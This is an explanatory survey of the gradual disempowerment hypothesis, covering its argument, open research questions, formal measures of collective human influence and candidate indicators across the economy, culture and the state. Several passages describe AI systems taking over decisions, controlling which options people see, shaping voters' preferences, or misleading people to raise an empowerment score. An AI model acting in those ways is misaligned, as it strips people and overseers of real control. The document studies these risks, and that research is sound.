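# Open Research Questions in Gradual Disempowerment and Structural AI Risk

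## What is gradual disempowerment, and which questions have its proponents left open?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, perhaps irreversibly, as artificial intelligence takes over the work that now makes those systems depend on people. People as a whole could end up with little say over their future even if no AI system rebels or schemes and each one does what its owner tells it to do.

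The term comes from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who set out the full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A version for the machine-learning conference ICML followed that summer as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper that defends a view and reports no experiments. Earlier work on catastrophic AI risk had mostly dealt with deliberate misuse, such as new bioweapons, or with a sudden takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals. Kulveit and his co-authors think a catastrophe could happen without either, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

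### The argument in steps

The paper's argument is about what it calls societal systems, large systems that people act on and that shape people's lives in return. It concentrates on the economy, culture and states, and starts from the premise that these systems are fairly well aligned with people. In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. By extension, a societal system is aligned if it broadly rewards and produces what people want.

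Two things keep social systems serving human interests. One is explicit control, which people exercise when they deliberately steer a system, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which arises because the system cannot run without people. A government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its population healthy, schooled and employed, whatever voters think. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it.

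AI could remove the need for people by doing their labour and thinking more cheaply. This would directly weaken the implicit influence people have because they are needed. It would also weaken the explicit influence they exert through votes and boycotts, which carry more weight when people can also withhold their work. AI may also make existing faults worse. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, an AI system may pursue that reward more effectively than a person would. For example, a media company might use AI to produce ever more addictive content.

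Competition then rewards those who remove people first. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), illustrates this with a hammer factory whose boss would rather keep the staff. A rival installs robots, customers buy the cheaper hammers, and the boss has to do the same as the rival or close. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, extends this reasoning to human managers and owners, arguing that they have a strong incentive to give up control once they only slow the company down.

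The first firms to adopt AI don't feel that they are losing anything. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has profiled the problem, notes that a firm whose trading software beats human traders experiences this as success, which leads its competitors to copy it. The loss of control shows later, for instance when a board overrules its AI advisers and the share price plummets because the advisers had the better strategy.

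Finally, disempowerment in any one of the three systems promotes it in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion, weakening the laws and attitudes that might have slowed them. Douglas used to illustrate this with AI systems that lobby. He later wrote in his *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* that the reality is more mundane, and that people are already trading the economic interest in AI for political influence, for their own local reasons.

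### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The state is the clearest case. A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages and fills its army and police with citizens has to worry about strikes, tax revolts and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies came to earn most of the national income, the treasury relied on taxing their profits, and machines did most of the fighting and policing, a general strike would do the government little harm. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore or manipulate them without risking its revenue or its army. It would also have AI tools for monitoring and persuading the public, so organised resistance would get harder just as it lost its leverage.

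Kulveit, speaking to CBS News, compared such states with today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway has a great deal of oil and is a democracy, so income that doesn't come from citizens' work is not enough by itself to make a state authoritarian. The comparison also understates the worry in one way, because an autocrat with oil still needs people to carry guns and run ministries. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the worst regimes in history relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. No state in history has been free of that limit, which makes the claim both alarming and hard to check.

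### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute, a distinction that the paper draws and that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes in its survey of related ideas. In relative disempowerment, people's share of resources and influence shrinks, but their standard of living may stay the same or rise. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, in the extreme case not even food and shelter.

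Relative and absolute disempowerment can differ widely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of all income today and 6 per cent after automation, in an economy that has grown a hundredfold. Their share has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but their income has risen tenfold. That gain may not last, because the remaining 6 per cent depends on property law and tax policy, and people with a small share of influence may be unable to defend either. An important question is therefore whether relative disempowerment is stable or leads to absolute disempowerment.

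Permanence is a further condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Under that definition, a society could have little influence for a long time without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could still recover. 80,000 Hours adds that some futures in which people are not in charge might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems running things well, or might be ones that humanity had chosen. It is concerned about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse.

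### Where it sits among AI risks

Gradual disempowerment is one kind of structural risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left something out. Both categories focus on the last link in a causal chain, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. A structural perspective focuses on how a technology changes the incentives and environment in which everyone acts, and how those incentives in turn affect what people do with the technology. The paper uses the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the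 railways mattered.) In practice, a risk is structural if changing one actor's behaviour would not lower it much. The hammer factory meets this test, since a boss who refuses to automate goes out of business and the industry automates anyway. Structural risk is broader than gradual disempowerment and also includes, for example, AI that makes nuclear missiles easier to find and so gives states a reason to strike early in a crisis.

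### What the proponents say they do not know

The 2025 paper names three research problems, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates in a discussion of military AI. The first is how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do (augmentation) from AI that takes their influence away (displacement). A doctor who uses AI to catch a missed diagnosis and a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends look the same in employment statistics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes how the distinction might become unclear across an economy. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, while the values in the teams' work drift away from those that people would have expressed by themselves.

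Human influence may decline past a tipping point, after which it is too weak to restore itself, and nobody knows where that point is or which signs would precede it. The military paper warns that the decline could be too subtle to detect until people have already ceded authority. The remaining problem is how to measure whether an intervention works, which requires some measure of human influence. The same paper says the field still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

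Douglas published a much longer list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, in May 2025. It ranges from history essays to new mathematics, and Douglas describes it as favoring breadth over depth.

Its first item concerns other risks from AI. The original argument holds those fixed and considers disempowerment alone, but in reality misaligned AI, coups and AI-accelerated research would all be happening at once, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Douglas's example is a government that merges all advanced AI work into a single national laboratory. He guesses that this would lower the risk of misaligned AI by easing the race between developers, and would also make misuse less likely. But it might make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against their own state.

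He also wants someone to build the best version of the main counterarguments and work out what each has to assume:

- People with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy AI systems or their owners use to gain influence, much as a small investor keeps pace with the market by buying an index fund. This is the strategy-stealing assumption.
- Aligned AI will help to solve the problem.
- Humanity will have every incentive to solve it anyway, so extra effort should go to other risks.
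- The technology will turn out to favour defence over attack, or citizens who organise over governments that oppress them.
- Total wealth will grow faster than the human share shrinks.
- More democracy, and perhaps less or better capitalism, would mostly be enough.

Two critiques from outside the group challenge the argument's premises. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's systems are aligned well enough to serve as the starting point. This only slightly weakens the prediction, because influence could still fall from a low starting level. It matters more for remedies that rely on existing institutions to correct themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out the society that has to adopt the technology. This objection is more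 serious. Kulveit and his co-authors do consider that governments and public attitudes could slow the process, and argue that economic pressure would weaken this resistance, but their paper does not measure how strong the resistance is.

Douglas also thinks many readers have reduced the argument to competition. In his view, some patterns gain influence without any competitive advantage, just as an addictive drug can spread without benefiting its users. He proposes two thought experiments to find out how much competition explains. In one, AI systems that bargain on people's behalf, called AI delegates, make trade so frictionless that the parties can settle any conflict with a deal. In the other, a single world government regulates all competition. Any danger that remains in both worlds has a source other than competition.

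Several items on Douglas's list belong to social science. Existing models mostly treat property rights, money and legal rights as fixed, but Douglas does not expect these to hold by default. He asks when they have broken down in the past and what keeps them stable now. He suggests studying Norway, the East India Company's rule in India, Japan before and after the Meiji Restoration, and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. He also wants indicators of disempowerment that governments can use, even though some governments may come to have an interest in reducing their citizens' influence. Developing these indicators is the project on the list he most wishes he could do himself.

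The technical items include simulations with hundreds of interacting AI agents, to see how ideas spread and whether groups of agents can escape bad but stable arrangements. Douglas also hopes for a theory of agents made up of other agents. A civilisation consists of people and shapes what they want, so giving individuals more power does not guarantee that the civilisation will serve them. He suggests that a good theory would explain why the United States Constitution has not led to a centralisation of power.

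Douglas would also like developers to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. A commenter under his post doubted that this would help, since full automation would presumably follow soon anyway. Douglas replied that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable and worth prolonging. The commenter also said they could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims, which is a fair complaint about a hypothesis with so many parts.

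The two lists overlap a good deal, and their items fall under a handful of questions:

- What does it mean for people collectively to have influence? Without an answer, nobody can separate augmentation from displacement.
- Which indicators would show that influence shrinking?
- Which feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state would matter most, and which would push back? The tipping points belong here, and so does the dispute over competition.
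- Which institutions, property and law among them, would go on serving people whose work nobody needs?
- What kinds of alignment research would help, given that making each AI system obey its owner is not enough? Complementary AI and the theory of composite agents are two candidates.
- What future should people aim for, and would working towards it make other AI risks worse? Douglas wants one option to stay on the table, that of never building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.
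- How can anyone test claims about slow, society-wide change before it is too late to act on the result? Simulations and historical cases are the methods on offer so far.

These questions vary widely in difficulty. Douglas expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours. His best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned general AI to work out the theory of composite agents.

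## What does it mean for people collectively to have influence?

Tracking the loss of human influence requires first deciding what counts as having it. Proposed definitions differ considerably, as two imaginary societies help show. In one, AI systems give everyone comfort, safety and plenty to do, but people have no part in deciding how the society runs. In the other, people vote in honest elections and the winners keep their promises, but AI systems have shaped what the voters want. Many readers will feel that people have lost something in both societies, although it is harder to say what they have lost in the second.

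The well-kept society resembles the Culture, the setting of Iain Banks's science-fiction novels, in which people live in abundance alongside superhuman AI systems called Minds. A commenter on the online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* asked whether people in the Culture are empowered, or pets, or maybe both, since they have no actual power over the Minds.

### The ability to reach many goals

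One prominent view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this view into a formula while studying whether AI agents would tend to seek power. Their agent moves between states of the world by choosing actions, and it collects a reward in each state. A reward function R assigns a reward to every state, so it represents one possible goal. The agent's power in state s is:

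POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under R from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is how well a perfectly competent agent could do from s, averaged over many goals it might have.

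Suppose the reward in each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can't leave its current state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that an AI would hardly empower someone by handing them a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. POWER does not capture this problem. If the remote has eight buttons, each leading permanently to a different state, POWER is 8/9 whether or not the buttons are labeled, because V assumes that the agent already knows the best move. Turner and colleagues relax that assumption in an appendix, but their main definition depends on it.

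*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that deals with the missing labels. Heitzig and Potham intend it as a quantity for AI systems to increase. They replace the perfect agent with a person who makes mistakes, follows habits and has limited information. For each goal the person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it. They raise each probability to a power greater than 1 (they favour squaring), so that reliable options count for more. They then add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives a score in bits.

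A person who has a remote control with eight labelled buttons and never presses the wrong one can reach any of eight goals for certain, and scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without labels, the person presses at random and reaches any given goal with probability 1/8. The squares of the eight probabilities add up to 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, so the score is log₂(1/8) = −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham also assume that people expect the AI system to do the worst thing it has not ruled out. A system that tries to raise the score therefore has a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond, for example by "properly labelling its buttons".

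More options can even lower the score. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate the best menu size for a person who chooses imperfectly. With squaring, it is about e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 3 this is about 19, and beyond that the added mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice. A commenter on the remote-control post similarly suggested that a piano is more empowering than software for editing raw sound waves, even though the software can produce any sound.

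These measures do worse on the two imaginary societies. People in the well-kept society can reach very many private goals, but they cannot run the society. Heitzig and Potham's axioms subtract nothing for an unreachable goal and give every goal equal weight. Being able to vote out a government counts the same as being able to repaint a bedroom, so enough new hobbies could make up for the loss of self-government.

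The persuaded voters' score doesn't change either, because both measures consider what people could achieve for any goal they might have, regardless of how they came by their actual goal. Basing the average on people's actual wants would make things worse. Turner and colleagues warn that POWER depends on the chosen distribution of goals, so if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. By the same logic, an AI system could raise people's POWER by persuading them to want only what it already provides. Heitzig and Potham similarly acknowledge that a system that maximised their own measure might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs made goals easier to reach. They suggest adding a penalty for this.

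Both definitions also start from a single agent, but hardly anyone has ever been able to change a tax law alone. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power to reach its shared goals. Such a definition would be closer to what the disempowerment argument is about, but they have not developed one.

### Membership of the group that decides

Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), takes a newer approach based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into a decision. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the choice. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive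 coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose influence. People may drop out of decision-making roles (human disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide (AI agenda control).

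An invented committee shows how the measures behave. The figures below are simple counts under majority rule and do not come from RAND.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people and four AI systems | 126 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
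| Five people, with an AI system choosing the options | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

If four AI members are added to the committee, people can carry a vote by themselves only if all five agree, even though the number of minimal coalitions rises from 10 to 126, which might suggest a healthy spread of power. The five people can still block any proposal by voting together, since the four AI systems are one vote short of a majority. Replacing three of the five people with AI systems is much worse for people, because the AI systems then have a majority and can decide every vote without the two who remain. The minimal coalitions are the same in number and size as on the original committee, and only their membership differs.

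Even the committee's composition can overstate human influence, because a simple count treats all coalitions as equally likely to form. Four copies of the same AI model would probably vote alike. They would then need only one of the five people to win, while the people would have to be unanimous to defeat them. This also matters outside committees. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and a few models will probably dominate AI agents at first, so a handful of decision-makers may in effect settle what millions of different people used to decide.

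The coalition approach clearly implies that people have no influence in the well-kept society, because no person there belongs to a decisive coalition. It also rates human influence in the persuaded society as complete, because every coalition there is made up of humans.

The same problem arises with agenda control, as the bottom row of the table shows. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three routes. The AI system casts no vote, and people never learn about the options it leaves out.

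Controlling the agenda can give someone more influence than a vote. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have 33 coins each, and a chair without a vote proposes new ways to divide the coins. A proposal passes if two of the three voters gain from it. The chair first offers Ann and Ben 34 coins each, gives Carla nothing and keeps 31. The chair then offers 35 to Ann, 1 to Carla and nothing to Ben, and finally 1 to Ben, 2 to Carla and nothing to Ann. Two voters gain from each proposal, so all three pass, and the chair ends up with 96 of the 99 coins.

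Ann, Ben and Carla do not look ahead, but doing so would not necessarily protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who does not vote but can choose each proposal as the voting unfolds. The setter has dictatorial power if the voters' preferences meet a condition called manipulability, which holds in many problems of dividing resources. Because the setter does not vote, a tally of who belongs to the decisive coalitions would leave the setter out.

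In their summary of the model, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems shape the options that people see, but they do not explain how the three metrics would measure agenda control. One could address this by defining coalitions over everything the group could do, including options that are never proposed. If an option can be adopted only after an AI system proposes it, the AI system belongs to every coalition that can adopt that option. The committee of five people would still have 10 minimal coalitions, but each would consist of three people and the AI system, so none would be all human. Applying this definition requires someone to know which options were never proposed.

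Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator and an AI dictator both meet this condition. So does a five-person committee that acts only when all its members agree, since its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. To judge whether the end state threatens human influence, we therefore also need to know who belongs to the coalition.

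### Getting what one wants, and being able to object

Whether people get what they want seems to measure welfare more than influence, since both imaginary societies pass that test easily. A stricter test is whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else. The well-kept society fails this test because the AI systems would carry on as before. The persuaded society still passes because a change in what voters want would change what the government does.

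Explaining what is wrong with the persuaded society requires asking whether voters would have wanted something different if the AI systems had had different aims. But parents, newspapers and advertisers also shape what people want, and few would say that this alone disempowers people. A definition that covers this case must therefore distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. One possible test is whether people would stand by their views after learning how they came to hold them, though a sufficiently persuasive system might instill views that pass this test too.

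Asking people how much influence they have is easy, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* lists self-report among the possible signs. It is weak evidence on its own, because the persuaded voters don't know anything is wrong, and Boudreaux thinks the loss of agency could feel like a convenience or a relief. Reports of lacking influence may be more useful, as an early sign that people feel shut out of decisions even when the formal process looks fine.

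The same post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more power than one who prompts an AI image generator and picks from whatever comes out. But prediction is not enough for influence, since prisoners can predict the prison timetable without having any say in it.

Being able to challenge a decision seems closer to what collective influence means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines meaningful agency roughly as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People need to know something about the reasons for a decision, though they do not have to supervise every action or understand every component. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* explains that without this information, the public cannot tell whether it would agree to what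 AI systems do on its behalf.

The well-kept society fails this test, since its people can't revise anything. The persuaded voters have the right to object but may never think of using it. Overseers who approve whatever an AI system recommends are in a similar position. Sending them cases they ought to reject would show whether they still exercise judgement. Even then, as one commenter noted, some failures would slip through, because people may spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability. Of the definitions so far, the ability to contest decisions best fits the intuitive idea of influence, but it is the hardest to quantify.

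### How much influence, for how long, and whose

A definition also has to separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses H, which runs from 0 to 1, for the level of effective human influence at a given time. It uses Q for the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process such as extensive delegation to AI.

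Either H or Q can fall while the other stays high. A country might let AI systems run its power grid but keep trained engineers and manual controls. This lowers its H, at least for electricity, but its Q could still be high. Another country might still make all its own decisions while closing its engineering schools, which lowers Q but leaves H high for now. Neither quantity is ready for use, because the paper offers no calibrated scale for H, and Q depends on the hazard and the period, so estimates are comparable only if those match.

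Coalition counts are closer to H than to Q. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover from the end state: AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. A list of who can currently outvote whom covers none of these reasons. RAND therefore recommends separately checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making if they had to.

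H also leaves open how influence is spread among people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes two forms of collective disempowerment: power may concentrate in small groups of people, or humans may lose it entirely. These are easy to confuse. Suppose that, on the committee of two people and three AI systems, all three systems obey one owner. Their coalition looks all-AI, but the owner controls its three votes. Everyone except the owner has lost control of the committee, but humanity as a whole has not. Counting coalitions would reveal this only if the count also recorded whom each AI system obeys.

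A measure of collective influence can take into account how power is distributed. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores with the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 5 bits each score 4 together. If one has 10 bits and the other has none, they score almost 0, even though their bits add up to the same number. At this setting, taking away someone's last bit, their last choice between two options, outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with a single bit. At ξ = 2, it outweighs any gain to three such people. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

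Without such a penalty, maximising the sum of everyone's power only partly protects the weakest. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant tried to maximise one user's empowerment, roughly how much that person's actions can affect what happens next. In 106 of the simulated layouts, this disempowered a bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander became more empowered in 52 per cent of those layouts, and their empowerment did not change significantly in the rest. The user also earned less reward than before.

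Combining total human influence and its distribution in a single index requires a moral judgement about how to weigh them, which is easy to miss when it is expressed as a parameter like ξ. It would be more transparent to report two separate figures, one for how much of the decision-making humans do and another for how evenly they share it. A coup by a small group with loyal AI systems would barely change the first figure but would sharply reduce the second.

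### How much influence did people have before AI?

Some evidence supports the objection that societies were not well aligned with people even before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers dispute this reading, partly because rich and average Americans want the same thing on most issues. But that agreement is a reason to distinguish influence from satisfied preferences. If ordinary people mostly get their way because the rich happen to agree with them, they have rather little influence.

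Kulveit and his co-authors claim only that today's systems serve people to some degree, not that these systems are just. To measure a decline in people's influence, researchers still need a baseline. If they treat the present level as healthy, they will count a return to existing inequalities as success, and without figures from before AI, they may blame it for older trends. In the United States, for example, the share of adults in the lowest literacy bands rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and most of that period came before chatbots were in wide use. Literacy is not the same as influence, but people who struggle to read a ballot measure are easier to sway.

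A measure of collective human influence that counts only the split between people and AI misses how influence is divided among people. In 1900, women could not vote in British parliamentary elections. The all-male electorate would still have received a perfect score on this measure, and the score would not have risen when women won the vote.

### What would make one definition win acceptance?

Researchers could start by trying to agree on a few dozen test cases, including the well-kept and persuaded societies, agenda control, and historical changes such as the extension of the vote. They could record how much influence they think people have in each case before seeing the result each measure gives. Some disagreement would probably remain, especially over persuasion, where the dispute is about values rather than facts.

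Experiments could rule out more of the candidate measures. In a mock legislature, for instance, researchers could give an AI system a secret goal and let it draft the options, brief the members, or cast votes. They would know how far the results had moved towards that goal, and could check which measures detected the shift from the records that a real legislature keeps. A measure that also predicted whether the members could take back control afterwards would be a strong candidate, because it would connect the level of influence to the chance of losing it permanently.

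A definition of influence may be accepted before such tests are done. Boudreaux told RAND that his team is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The definition used in the first widely adopted audit could become the standard simply because everyone's figures depend on it. If that definition counts votes but ignores who chose the options, developers could pass the audit even if their systems choose what people vote on.

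## What could be measured to show that human influence is shrinking?

Some of the figures that statisticians, companies and academics collect on work, media and politics might shift as human influence shrinks, though no statistical office tracks that influence directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators for each societal system but gives no current values for most of them. The table lists the main indicators, who has the data for each, and what besides a loss of influence could change the number.

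| Indicator | Do data exist? | Who holds them | What else could move the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Yes, for decades | Statistical offices | Trade, market power, accounting rules |
| AI's share of output | No | AI companies and their customers, in pieces | Falling AI prices |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | No public series | Banks, payment firms, advertising platforms | The definition of "unsupervised" |
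| Share of widely consumed content made by people | In part | Media platforms | Labelling rules, mixed authorship |
| Depth of attachment to AI | In part | AI companies, survey researchers | Loneliness, willingness to admit it |
| AI's role in drafting law | Hardly any | Legislatures, ministries, lobbyists | Disclosure rules, fashions in style |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, the texts are public | Legislatures | Wider subject matter, drafting habits |
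| How far policy follows opinion | Yes, but slow and disputed | Academics | Changes in opinion itself |

### The economy

Labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall ought to stand out. But a US Bureau of Labor Statistics measure that covers only businesses fell by several percentage points in the 2000s. Today's AI can't have caused that drop, and economists still disagree about what did.

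Labour share is more informative alongside consumer spending, which has stayed at around 70 per cent of US output. If labour share fell while consumer spending held steady, people would be living on investments or government payments. They might be comfortable, but they would depend on whoever protects that income. If both fell for many years, a growing part of the economy would be producing for something other than households. A fall of only a few years could reflect a boom in building data centres, which also lowers consumer spending's share. Total output would not show this shift, because the economy could grow fast while AI operations absorbed most of the growth.

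Kulveit and his co-authors also want statisticians to report AI's share of output separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, so what an AI system earns is counted as its owner's profit. Even a separate figure could understate AI's role, because the share would shrink as AI got cheaper. Suppose a firm with $1 million in sales pays its clerks $500,000, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $20,000. The AI now does all the clerks' work but accounts for only 2 per cent of sales, and the other $480,000 goes into profits or lower prices. A low share would therefore not show that AI was doing little of the work.

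Unsupervised spending by AI systems would show more directly who makes decisions. Banks and payment companies could in principle measure it, but they would first need to agree on what counts as supervision. Someone who gives an AI agent $500 a month for groceries has approved the budget but not the individual purchases. Trading software has for years bought and sold without human approval of each order, so a loose definition of "unsupervised" would make even the first measurement alarmingly high.

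*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, because the evidence is spread over separate statistics on investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data-centre electricity and job forecasts. Corporate AI investment, for instance, was $252.3 billion in 2024. Comparing these figures is sensible, but they all measure how far AI has spread and don't show whether a person could still overrule it.

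### Culture

Any measure of the share of media made by humans has to weight each item by its audience, since a music service could receive a million AI-made songs that nobody plays. Media platforms know what people watch, read and listen to, but they often don't know who or what made it. Authorship is also a matter of degree. A novelist may take a plot from a chatbot and write every sentence, while a presenter may read out a script written entirely by AI.

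Even a perfect count of human-made content would not measure the influence of recommendation systems. If people made all the content but an AI system chose what each person saw, the human share would still be 100 per cent. RAND's coalition counts similarly omit the influence of whoever sets the agenda.

Chatbot companies hold the best records of how attached people are to AI, because people tell chatbots things they may not say in a survey. Kulveit and his co-authors also suggest testing whether AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. These tests are fairly easy to run, but they only measure how a model could influence people, who may ignore what it produces.

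### The state

Evidence on AI in lawmaking is thin. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis of speeches in Britain's House of Commons that looked for sudden jumps in language typical of chatbots and concluded that members were almost certainly using chatbots to write speeches. Style is weak evidence, since people also pick up phrases from what they read. A reliable record would require legislatures to log which passages of a bill came from AI, but the log would omit text from lobbyists who didn't disclose that they used AI.

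Legislation is easier to study because anyone can count its words and cross-references. This complexity is meant to indicate whether people can understand the law, but AI could make it a less reliable measure. A chatbot might explain an 800-page bill to someone who would never have opened it. That person would understand more law than before but would depend on the chatbot. A better test would be whether lawyers can work out what the text requires without AI help.

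International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, publishes indices of political institutions covering 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. The indices draw on 155 indicators and have no single score. They offer a baseline from before AI, but a decline in them would not show what caused it.

The measure closest to what most people mean by political influence is how far policy follows public opinion. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) shows how hard this is to measure even without AI. The study used 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among middle-income and affluent Americans, recorded major interest groups' positions, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. When they included all three possible influences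 in one statistical model, middle-income opinion had almost no independent effect, while affluent opinion had a large one. The government adopted about 18 per cent of changes that one in five affluent Americans favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured.

In a reply, *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups wanted different outcomes on only 185 of the questions. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent. But in his earlier book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens examined questions on which support in the two groups differed by at least ten percentage points, and found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent and bore almost no relation to those of the middle class. Largely the same data therefore support either a near-tie or near-total dominance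 by the affluent, depending on which disagreements one counts. Omar Bashir (2015) also tested the original study's statistical method on simulated data and concluded that it tends to understate the influence of ordinary citizens.

AI would make the match between policy and public opinion harder to use as an indicator. If each policy is allowed four years, the result for a question put to voters in 2026 is not final until 2030. More seriously, policy could match opinion better because AI systems had shaped the opinion. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 disempowerment paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to seem more representative at first. If he is right, the indicator would improve in the early years of a decline in human influence.

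### Adoption is not disempowerment

Almost all of these numbers would change if people used more AI, even if they lost nothing by it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code. Programmers there have not necessarily lost any influence that matters, and many would welcome the help. People still have agency, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, if they can change the goals, the rules and who is in charge.

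The rate of AI adoption doesn't show how much influence people still have. Two companies could both have an adoption rate of 100 per cent, with AI writing all their software. At one, managers scrapped a product last month after customers complained, and they changed AI suppliers the year before. At the other, nobody has rejected an AI proposal for two years, and nobody knows what would happen if they tried.

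Researchers could tell these companies apart by interviewing staff, as the measurement post suggests. Interviews reveal what people think they could change and why they have stopped trying. But interviews are slow and depend on people noticing what they have lost.

Override rates, meaning how often people reject what an AI system recommends, are easy to collect because many organisations already log approvals, but they are nearly useless on their own. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects those 20 has the same 2 per cent override rate as a careless one who rejects 20 at random and probably catches none of the errors. As the system improves, the careful reviewer's rate will fall towards zero, which is also the rate of someone who approves everything without reading it.

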